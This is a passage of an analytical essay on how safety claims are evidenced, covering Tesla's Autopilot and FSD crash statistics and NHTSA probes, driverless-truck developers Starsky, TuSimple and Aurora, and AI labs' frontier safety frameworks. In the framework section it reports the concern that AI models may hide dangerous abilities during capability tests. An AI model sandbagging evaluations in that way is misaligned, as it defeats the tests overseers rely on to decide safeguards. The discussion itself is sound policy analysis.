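Tesla had not published its mix of roads, so Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, took it from a study that followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, for 323,384 miles. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93 per cent of Autopilot miles but only 30 per cent of manual miles. A separate study of about 3,500 US drivers supplied the difference in risk. Those drivers did 28 per cent of their miles on freeways and crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads.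 To estimate Autopilot's crash rate on that national mix, Goodall's method amounts to:

adjusted rate = reported rate × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01)

For the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raises Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The manual rate barely changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because people driving their Teslas manually already drove on roughly the national mix. Over all 11 quarters, the adjustment reduces Autopilot's average advantage from 43 per cent to 10 per cent, and in two quarters Autopilot has the higher adjusted rate.

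Goodall also adjusted for age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners. Fewer than 1 per cent were under 25, compared with 12 per cent of licensed US drivers, and young drivers crash far more often. The adjustment raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 per cent. It affects comparisons between Tesla drivers and the general public, but not between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall assumed the same owners drove in both modes.

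The 10 per cent figure depends on which crashes are counted. Goodall used crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police, judging these the closest match to Tesla's definition. In the same data, airbag crashes were about as common on freeways as elsewhere, so using them instead would remove the need for most of the correction, but there were only about nine such crashes. Goodall's study is better evidence that Tesla's published figures couldn't establish a benefit than it is of how large any benefit might be.

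### What Tesla has changed

In November 2025 Tesla published a new FSD report that separates highways from other roads and major collisions from minor ones. By February 2026 it had added totals. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* lists more than 16,000 major collisions in about 35 billion miles of manual driving with active safety features, or one per 2.2 million miles. Tesla's estimate for all US vehicles was one per 660,000 miles. The average US vehicle therefore had about 3.3 times as many major collisions per mile as these manually driven Teslas, so FSD can't account for the whole gap between Teslas using FSD and the US average.

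Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, made the same point about the November report in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. In Tesla's highway figures, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision. That was 5.9 times as far as the US average but, according to Koopman, only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks many of the safety features of a new one.

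The US average has other problems. Tesla derives it from federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, including those without an airbag deployment, but counts its own major collisions mostly by airbag deployments, which makes Tesla look better. The federal data also omit crashes not reported to the police, which has the opposite effect. Because the federal sources have no matching split by road type, Tesla takes the split from its own manually driven cars and applies it to the whole country.

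In the November report, that split implied about three times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. If we use 3 instead of 2.01 in Goodall's calculation, Autopilot's 10 per cent advantage becomes a disadvantage of about 18 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the ratio comes from later years and depends on Tesla's unclear definition of a highway.

Tesla's best argument compares FSD with manually driven Teslas rather than with the US average. Tesla calls this comparison "the most direct and statistically valid" because both groups use the same kind of cars and the same data collection. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD than with manual driving with active safety, depending on the class of road. Differences in road type can't easily explain the gap,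 since it appears on every class. The European evidence is thinner. EVwire reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD, a rate 4.1 times lower than for manual driving, but with so few collisions the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 8.

Drivers still choose when to use FSD, and may switch it off when driving gets difficult. Koopman cites reports that it turns itself off in sun glare. Tesla also still counts only crashes within five seconds of FSD being active, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. Tesla's FSD total therefore leaves out a crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over. Koopman concluded that the November report showed "nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety. That seems too harsh for the newer figures by road class, but they measure a driver and software working together, so they are not evidence of how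 the software would perform with nobody ready to correct it.

A shift toward city driving may now be lowering Tesla's miles per collision. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, treats the recent fall in this figure as a sign of declining safety. It also calculates that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 per cent in the November 2025 report to 42 per cent in October 2026. The extra city driving would cause some decline even if the software had stayed equally safe on each kind of road.

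### Investigations and withheld crash descriptions

Regulators have focused on particular dangerous behaviours rather than average crash rates. Koopman notes that Tesla has already recalled FSD over dangerous driving behaviour. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over possible failures to obey traffic signals and stop signs.

Another investigation, EA26002, concerns crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek, reports that it covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal. The investigation has reached the engineering-analysis stage, the last before NHTSA either closes a case or pursues a recall. NHTSA asked for records behind an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Tesla began removing forward radar from its cars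 in 2021. The agency also asked whether 15 marketing statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, implied more automation than the system offers.

When Koopman wrote about the November report, NHTSA was also investigating Tesla's crash reporting. He argued that any rate built on Tesla's counts was suspect until that inquiry ended. He was especially concerned about the most severe crashes, because they can destroy the equipment that sends the alert. He knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. In the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla said it did not have a crash report that the car had sent. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly liable and ordered it to pay more than $200 million (Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025)).

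The federal crash reports could help outsiders check Tesla's figures, but Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold much of the reports' content as confidential business information. Koopman wrote that no other company redacts as much. The effect is clearest in fatal crashes. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, that nobody had publicly linked to Autopilot or FSD. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November.

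These counts don't show that Tesla's systems are becoming more dangerous, because drivers may also be using them for more miles. A report that a system was engaged also doesn't prove that it caused the crash. The crash description might settle that question, but Tesla often withholds it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped.

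### The robotaxi service

On 22 July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Readers can't check this claim because they can't tell which crashes Tesla considers notable. That month Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new robotaxi crash reports from Tesla, including one for a collision involving a remote operator.

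Even if "notable" meant any crash with an injury, the claim would be weak evidence. At 95 per cent confidence, driving 380,000 miles without such a crash rules out only rates above about 7.9 per million miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's studies is lower than that in every city.

By August, Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors on board (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 19 November, Loynds (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the service now operated around the clock in all its cities and that Tesla had reported more than 40 robotaxi incidents. Eight involved the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seat robotaxi. Four of those cars were driverless, all in Austin, and the other four had human supervisors. Many of the collisions were minor, such as one with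 an SUV at 0.4 mph, but a 5 mph crash in Austin led to hospital treatment. These robotaxi reports reveal more than the redacted driver-assistance reports because they include speeds and what the car hit.

A remote operator was in control in five of the robotaxi crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, observes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. However, the data contain only crashes, so a takeover that went well would never appear. To judge the operators, we would need to know how often they take over. The five crashes do show that remote driving brings its own risk. Waymo's remote staff usually avoid that risk by answering requests for guidance from the car instead of steering it.

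NHTSA is also deciding whether to grant a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency opened its file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on 9 October. The file lists three video links as evidence and records no crashes.

### The Cybercab audit and Zoox's petition

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, the day service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the audit will examine the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did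 not apply.

US manufacturers normally certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. Tesla argues that rules about manual controls don't apply to a car without a driver, according to DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. This is partly reasonable, because a brake pedal adds little safety to a car that nobody is supposed to drive. NHTSA has begun rewriting its standards on brake pedals, mirrors, lighting and wipers for automated vehicles. But the existing standards remain in force until it finishes, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports. The plan to change these standards suggests that NHTSA thinks they still apply.

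A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which a company officer had to answer under oath. In its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), NHTSA asks which standards Tesla considers inapplicable and why, and demands any evidence that the cars fail a standard, even from tests Tesla regards as invalid. It also asks whether Tesla fitted temporary driver controls to certify the cars. If it did, Tesla must explain how removing them complies with the ban on disabling required safety equipment. Another request quotes the braking standard's requirement that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The audit is open, and as Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) points out, the order does not establish that Tesla did anything wrong.

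Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also has a vehicle without a steering wheel, but it petitioned NHTSA for an exemption. The agency approved a limited commercial deployment in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. An exemption lets a company depart from a standard that applies to its vehicle, whereas Tesla argues that the standards don't apply. Zoox's approval doesn't prove that its cars are safer, but it settled the legal question before the approved service began, while Tesla began its service before NHTSA had examined the question.

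Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the order and received an extension to 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that Tesla had responded, but that the public version contains a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA can read Tesla's reasoning but the public can't, so outsiders can't currently check Tesla's statement that the Cybercab meets all applicable standards.

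Tesla has opened invitation-only orders for the Cybercab at $29,990, with deliveries due in December (Malik, 2026, *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet*). If NHTSA finds that the certification was wrong, some of the cars may already belong to private owners.

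## Starsky Robotics, TuSimple and Aurora: three developers of driverless trucks

Tesla put robotaxis on the road without publishing a safety self-assessment. Three developers of driverless trucks, Starsky Robotics, TuSimple and Aurora, had each published one by June 2019, according to a list from NIST, the US standards institute. All three also described their conditions for taking the driver out of the cab. A mistake about those conditions can do more harm with a truck than with a car, because a truck needs much more distance to stop. In version 2.0 of its self-assessment, TuSimple estimated that a truck travelling at 65 mph has to reliably detect and track objects 300 to 500 metres ahead.

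### Starsky's highway run

Starsky, a San Francisco start-up, tried to automate only the simplest part of a trucker's job. On the highway, software would hold the lane and match the truck's speed to the traffic. Between the highway and the depot, an experienced trucker in an office would drive by remote control.

Starsky Robotics released its self-assessment in December 2018. In a summary of it, its director of safety policy gave the threshold for deployment as "no unreasonable risk", meaning that an unmanned truck had to be at least as safe as the trucks already on US roads. Starsky would choose the exact routes and specify the lighting, weather and traffic conditions in which its trucks could use them. It divided highway driving into narrow tasks, such as staying in lane, and set a performance standard for each. If a truck couldn't find the lane markings on a road in bad weather, Starsky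 would not run it there in that weather.

Trucking can tolerate such tight limits, as Starsky's founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, explained in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky's Seltz-Axmacher on Autonomous Trucks*. A typical truck covers about 450 miles a day, so a driverless one could wait 10 to 15 hours at rest stops for rain or heavy traffic to clear and still cover that distance.

On 16 June 2019 Starsky sent a truck with nobody in it 9.4 miles along Florida's Turnpike. CCJ's *Starsky makes truck history with record unmanned run* (2019) describes near-perfect weather, light traffic, an empty trailer, and escort vehicles in front and behind. A remote driver about 200 miles away steered the truck out of a rest area, and the software took over at 30 mph. The remote driver then ordered one lane change, monitored the truck as it travelled at 55 mph, and took it off the highway. The remote driver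 drove only about 0.2 miles of the trip, according to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida*.

On that run, Starsky kept its two published commitments about selected routes and remote drivers. Its staff had driven the route heavily for two months beforehand with a safety driver on board. Seltz-Axmacher judged readiness by counting consecutive trips on which the safety driver did not have to intervene, and said only that Starsky wanted "a large number" of them. The measure is sensible, but it takes a great many trips to show much. By the 95 per cent formula used earlier for Waymo's miles, the chance of needing the driver on the next trip could still be 1 per cent after 300 such trips in a row.

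He acknowledged that one run proved little. He told the magazine it would probably have taken another couple of years of work to drive the same stretch all day, every day.

### Why Starsky closed

Starsky shut down in March 2020. In his closing essay, quoted in FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*, Seltz-Axmacher wrote that documenting and fixing failures earned the company no credit with investors because "all of that work is invisible". Investors preferred competitors whose trucks could sometimes change lanes by themselves or drive on surface streets, although making such features reliable took 10 to 1,000 times more effort than making them work sometimes. The press was no more interested in the safety work, and a reporter to whom Starsky pitched its self-assessment wrote mostly about remote driving.

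This is one founder's account, and he blames his company's failure on one of its strengths. But his essay also gives less flattering reasons. Starsky planned to operate trucks itself, and he wrote that investors would rather back a smaller business with a 90 per cent margin than a larger one with 50 per cent. In another passage, quoted in FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*, he blamed timing "more than anything else".

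Paul Schlegel, who ran Starsky's trucking operations, described a more immediate cause. A funding round collapsed in November 2019 when an investor withdrew at the last minute, he said in FreightWaves' *Mass layoffs reported after Starsky Robotics fails to find buyer, investors*. The company's conventional trucking fleet, which was supposed to help pay for the engineering, was losing money as freight rates fell and insurance and lease costs rose. Schlegel also told Overdrive's *'Venture capital is a little fickle'* that investors disliked owning so many physical assets. A commentator quoted by Transport Topics thought Starsky had come under pressure from its many competitors as companies pursued full automation.

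TuSimple's funding also counts against the idea that safety work caused Starsky to close. TuSimple had published a self-assessment too, and by early 2020 it had raised about $298 million, compared with Starsky's $20.3 million. Investors evidently did not avoid companies that wrote about safety, though they may have ignored what those companies wrote. Seltz-Axmacher's essay is fair evidence that careful engineering brought one start-up no financial reward, but Starsky's business model and failed funding round explain its closure better than its safety work does.

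### What TuSimple published before its crash

TuSimple's self-assessment is undated, but its company history stops in November 2020, so it almost certainly appeared well before the crash in April 2022. It includes several testable commitments. Two people rode in each test truck, a safety operator at the wheel and a safety engineer who monitored the system. TuSimple left the truck maker's safety features switched on, which Uber had not done with its Volvos. The software constantly monitored every safety-critical component and validated "all data and timestamps" to detect when the truck needed to make a safe stop.

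TuSimple added statistics in September 2021. *First Look at Telematics Study Reveals Significant Safety Advantages* (2021) compared its trucks with human-driven ones on events such as harsh acceleration. These events show how smoothly a truck drives but very little about rare software faults. TuSimple's trucks still had safety operators on board to step in.

The auditor TÜV SÜD reviewed how TuSimple selected, trained and supervised its test drivers and found that the procedures met industry guidance, according to Fleet News Daily's *Leading Independent Auditor "Greenlights" TuSimple Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Safety Processes*. The review is independent evidence about the procedures, but not evidence that a crew followed them on a particular day. At Uber, the written rules for drivers had been stricter than daily practice.

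The most detailed document was the *Driver-Out Pilot Safety Framework* (TuSimple, 2021), dated 9 December 2021. It based its safety case for sending out a truck with nobody in it on the claims that the truck was safe to operate on its route and that the staff and procedures around it were adequate. Before the first run, a committee of senior executives, including the chief executive, had to make sure the company had followed the framework. An operator would confirm that every check had passed before signalling the truck to begin a mission. A software interlock and several authentication steps were meant to prevent the truck from running in the wrong mode.

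On 22 December a TuSimple truck drove 80 miles in Arizona in an hour and twenty minutes with nobody on board (Electrek's *TuSimple successfully operates 80-mile autonomous semi truck ride on public roads* (2021)). Heavy Duty Trucking reports that a survey vehicle drove more than five miles ahead to look for anomalies. A second vehicle followed and could trigger a safe stop, and police followed half a mile back.

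In a WBUR (2022) interview published on 1 April 2022, Cheng Lu, until recently the chief executive, said the run "demonstrates that we're safe". A single 80-mile trip without a crash can't show that, because at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only crash rates above about one every 27 miles. Lu also cited six million miles of preparation, which is much more relevant, but safety operators had been on board to correct the software's mistakes.

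### The old command that turned the wheel

Five days after the interview appeared, a TuSimple truck with two people on board turned sharply left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the truck was following a computer-generated command that was several minutes old while the safety driver tried to steer against it.

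Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Developer Under Federal Investigation After Highway Crash Prompts Safety Issues* summarises an internal account of the cause obtained by *The Wall Street Journal*. Someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the driving system before engaging it. The software then carried out a left-turn command it had generated about two and a half minutes earlier. A truck at 60 mph covers two and a half miles in that time, so the command no longer matched the road ahead.

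TuSimple blamed the crew for the crash, telling NHTSA that the operator and test engineer had engaged self-driving mode without completing all the set-up steps and that its technology was not at fault, according to KGUN 9's *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*. The crash drew wider attention after someone leaked dashcam footage to a YouTuber, and The Verge's *TuSimple reportedly tried to pass off a self-driving truck crash* (2022) covered the dispute that followed. Specialists in automated driving argued that the company's own documents showed fundamental problems with its technology.

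The specialists had the better argument. TuSimple said the crew made a mistake, but skipping a step is an ordinary error that the design should have anticipated. The software let the crew engage a system that wasn't ready, then carried out an out-of-date command to turn sharply on a highway. Checking the command's age or limiting steering at speed could have prevented the turn. In a statement quoted by CDLLife, TuSimple said it had grounded its fleet and added "new automated system checks" to prevent the error from recurring. That remedy supports the specialists' view, because it suggests the software could have had such checks from the start.

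FreightWaves reports that TuSimple later accepted that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible. But when the federal investigation closed in March 2023, the company still described the cause as human error (Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident*).

TuSimple therefore broke its commitment to validate all data and timestamps. The crew may have bypassed the check by skipping the reboot, but the self-assessment made no exception for that. The company kept its commitment to have two people in the truck, at least on that day. Its compliance with the start-up routine in the December framework is harder to judge. TuSimple itself said the crew did not complete the required steps, but the framework applied only to the driver-out pilot, and this truck had a driver. The April truck lacked a protection similar to the interlock described for the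 pilot.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, opened a "safety compliance investigation" in a letter of 26 May 2022, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). TuSimple's own report said the truck was inside its operational design domain, so unfamiliar roads or conditions cannot explain the turn. TuSimple (2023) announced on 2 March 2023 that the FMCSA had closed the case without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one. That outcome doesn't settle whether the software was at fault, though Transport Topics' headline used the word "cleared". Nobody published an independent reconstruction like the NTSB's for Uber or Exponent's for Cruise, so the best public evidence on the cause is still a leaked document and the company's own statements.

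### How Aurora's safety case is built

Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit in December 2020, published its safety-case framework on 17 August 2021. The first version contained the top four levels of claims, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Aurora uses the framework to derive a separate safety case for each type of vehicle and operation.

The argument starts from one claim, that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* divides it among five principles, each with its own claim:

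| Principle | What Aurora has to show |
|---|---|
| G1. Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation |
| G2. Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks |
| G3. Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and resolves every identified issue that poses an unreasonable risk |
| G4. Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
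| G5. Trustworthy | The organisation behind the vehicle is trustworthy |

Engineers then divide each of these claims into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly. Under G3, for example, Aurora lists claim G3.1: "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety." A safety performance indicator is a measurement that can show that part of the safety argument is false.

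*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes lagging from leading indicators. Lagging indicators measure harm or danger on the road, such as crashes, near misses and traffic violations. Leading indicators, such as sensor faults or failures to detect objects, can give earlier warning. The share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally would be a lagging indicator. TuSimple could have used a count of out-of-date commands reaching the steering as a leading indicator.

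Aurora's evidence for a claim may include test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments. For claim G3.1, a team might submit a list of indicators with the limit at which each requires action, the measurements, and records of what managers did when an indicator crossed its limit. A reviewer would then check whether the list covers the main hazards and the limits are strict enough.

Even perfect evidence for G3.1 would not establish G3, because a company can measure near misses carefully and never fix their cause. G3 also needs support from claims about investigating and correcting problems. Establishing G3 would show little about how well the truck drives, which is the subject of G1. The top-level claim needs all five branches. Aurora's slide deck *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) explains why a safety case needs both an argument and evidence: "An argument without evidence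 is baseless", while "evidence without an argument is trivial".

The method closely matches UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles published in 2020, and Aurora's slides define a safety case in almost the same words as the standard. Wagner and Carlan explain that the standard prompts engineers to check whether they have considered particular issues. The standard also calls for monitoring after deployment, reassessment when the system changes, and independent assessment. TuSimple had used UL 4600 more loosely, as "a rough checklist".

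UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable crash rate, so a company can follow it and still choose a weak safety target. Aurora's top-level claim has the same limitation because of the word "acceptably". Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* acknowledges that some risk always remains, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

### Closing the case before the 2025 launch

At Aurora, a Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives makes that decision. Aurora (2022) described the process in December 2022, more than two years before the launch. Staff select the claims that apply to a planned operation and assign each to a team, which gathers evidence. Reviewers then assess whether the evidence is sufficient. The board receives a progress report every quarter and can approve the operation, restrict it or postpone it.

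Aurora's safety case had about 200 claims for driving with an operator at the wheel. Without an operator it had almost 500, and about 550 if customers owned and ran the trucks. The case needs so many more claims because much of the safety argument depends on the operator, and without one Aurora has to show that something else will do each of the operator's jobs, from noticing a fault to dealing with the police after a crash.

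Aurora promised in the same post not to deploy "until we have a strong, evidence-based argument" for the technology's safety. To close the safety case, it needed enough evidence for every applicable claim and the board's approval. In October 2024 Aurora postponed its launch from the end of that year to April 2025, saying it still had validation work to finish. It published a Driverless Safety Report in March 2025 and began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston about a month later. The delay suggests the process could hold up a launch, though a company may also postpone a product for commercial reasons or because it doesn't work well enough.

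Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. Aurora complied but said its safety case showed that the person wasn't necessary for safe operation. Paccar knew the hardware in detail and wanted a precaution that Aurora's board had considered unnecessary, even though the board's approval was supposed to cover the whole vehicle. The request doesn't prove that Aurora's software was unsafe, since it concerned the truck itself.

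Aurora's framework, like Uber's and Waymo's, leaves out the evidence, so outsiders can't use it to judge which company was right. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the disclosures of Aurora and other developers as limited in scope and their test protocols as largely inaccessible. They also write that no systematic programme of third-party testing exists.

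Liu and colleagues propose such a programme, which gives them an interest in finding a need for it, but it could check a safety case without access to a company's secrets. One test puts the vehicle through set situations, much like a driving test. The other simulates ordinary traffic but makes dangerous events more frequent, then weights each result by how often the event occurs in reality, which gives an estimated crash rate from far fewer simulated miles. A company's claim to be "acceptably safe" could then be compared with an independent estimate.

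### Did the companies wait for their own conditions?

All three companies published a condition for removing the driver, but none made it easy to check.

**Starsky** required an unmanned truck to be at least as safe as those already on the road. In his closing essay, Seltz-Axmacher put the chance of a fatal accident on the 9.4-mile run in 2019 at one in a million. At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk over that distance is about one in nine million. By his estimate, the run was roughly nine times as dangerous per mile as average driving.

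The comparison is rough, because the national rate covers all vehicles and he may have meant one in a million as an upper limit. The condition also applied to deployment, not to a single escorted test. Starsky never started regular driverless service, so it did not break its condition. It ran out of money before the condition could constrain it.

**TuSimple** set the most precise condition. Its December 2021 framework required a predetermined number of validation miles "without any unplanned disengagements" before the driver-out run. To confirm that TuSimple met this condition, an outsider would need the number and a log of disengagements on those miles. Arizona, unlike California, did not collect disengagement reports, so no regulator has the records and outsiders cannot check the commitment. The commitment is also weaker because TuSimple finished the framework 13 days before the run, when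 it probably already knew whether it would meet the target.

**Aurora** announced its condition for launching long before it could know when it would meet it, and it postponed the launch while it continued working on its safety case. Of the three developers, it offers the best evidence of having waited. But Aurora set the standard, gathered the evidence and decided that the evidence was enough, so the public can confirm that it followed a process but not that the resulting argument was strong. The only visible challenge to its decision came from Paccar, which had its own reasons for caution and enough influence over the trucks to get a person back behind the wheel.

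## AI labs' safety frameworks and the laws that now require them

Each AI lab writes its own frontier safety framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model is safe to release, just as Aurora judges whether its own driverless trucks are ready. A California law now requires the largest labs to publish their frameworks and follow them, a legal duty Aurora does not have.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

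### How a framework is meant to work

A lab starts with threat models, which are plausible ways an AI model could lead to severe harm. The most common involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each, the lab defines one or more capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it needs stronger safeguards.

Microsoft, for example, uses four risk levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A low-risk model gives no more than public information. A medium-risk model gives a person with PhD-level training some help in developing a known threat. A high-risk model gives meaningful help to such an expert in developing a new threat, or to someone with an ordinary science education in developing a known one. A critical-risk model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for someone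 with little skill to develop.

The lab then tests the model against its thresholds. A model can do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a poorly worded request, so testers try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. In one kind of test, an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

If a model reaches a threshold, the lab applies two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the lab's restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get the model to do. Someone in the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allowed "general availability deployment" only after a governance body had approved a safety case for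 each threshold the model had reached.

METR checked which of these elements each of the 12 frameworks contained:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
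| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 | None |

These counts show which topics a company wrote about, not how firmly it committed itself. xAI is counted as having capability thresholds, but its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so no record could show that xAI had violated it. All 12 companies also reserve the right to update their frameworks, and Anthropic has revised its own since METR's comparison.

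A car that does badly in a test isn't ready to launch, but an AI model that does badly in a test of its ability to help build weapons is easier to release, because it needs fewer safeguards. A lab in a hurry therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly, so it matters that five of the 12 frameworks contain nothing on elicitation.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that labs treat test results as if they were the model's actual abilities. A test gives only a lower bound on those abilities, because a better tester might later get a model to complete a dangerous task that it failed before. Models may also learn to hide an ability during tests. To show how often companies overlook this, the three writers insert the missing words into quotations from the frameworks. For example, where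 Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose risks of severe harm", they add that these are the models Google *assesses* to pose such risks.

Second, Collman and his colleagues criticize the labs for listing the dangers they can foresee without estimating the total risk. None of the five frameworks they reviewed states how much risk would be acceptable or describes a process for estimating probabilities. Anthropic's March 2025 policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company thought the ability was not yet understood well enough. Collman and his colleagues reply that poor understanding is a reason to assume the risk is higher. They cite NASA, which publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

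The three published the essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, and they believe that building superintelligent AI at the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster. They therefore expect any honest estimate to count against the labs. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework and a draft of xAI's, and Google has since added harmful manipulation to the threats its framework covers.

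Their point about lower bounds holds whatever one thinks about superintelligence. The demand for numbers is harder to meet, because an estimate of dangers that nobody has thought of is mostly a guess. But labs need such estimates more than car companies do. Waymo never published its pre-launch risk targets, but outsiders could later judge its cars by their crashes. Nobody can judge the risk of a catastrophe that way, because the first failure might be the catastrophe itself. Even a poor written estimate would at least give critics an assumption to challenge.

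Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their policies flexible. Microsoft writes that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. If a lab ties its safeguards to a score on one benchmark, every model may reach that score a year later, or a high score may turn out to have little to do with danger. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks more than most other companies, which makes their thresholds easier to check but not necessarily better.

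Some companies also want flexibility because of competition. Several frameworks published around the February 2025 deadline contained disclaimers that let the company depart from its safeguards if competitors were doing less. That is understandable, but it leaves the public with the least protection when competitive pressure is highest. Uncertainty about AI risk is a good reason to leave the definition of a threshold open, but it doesn't justify vagueness about who decides on a release, when the tests take place or when the results are published.

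### Studies that scored the companies

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, using a language model to help find documents, and gave the company a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that it had kept its promise.

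The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places.

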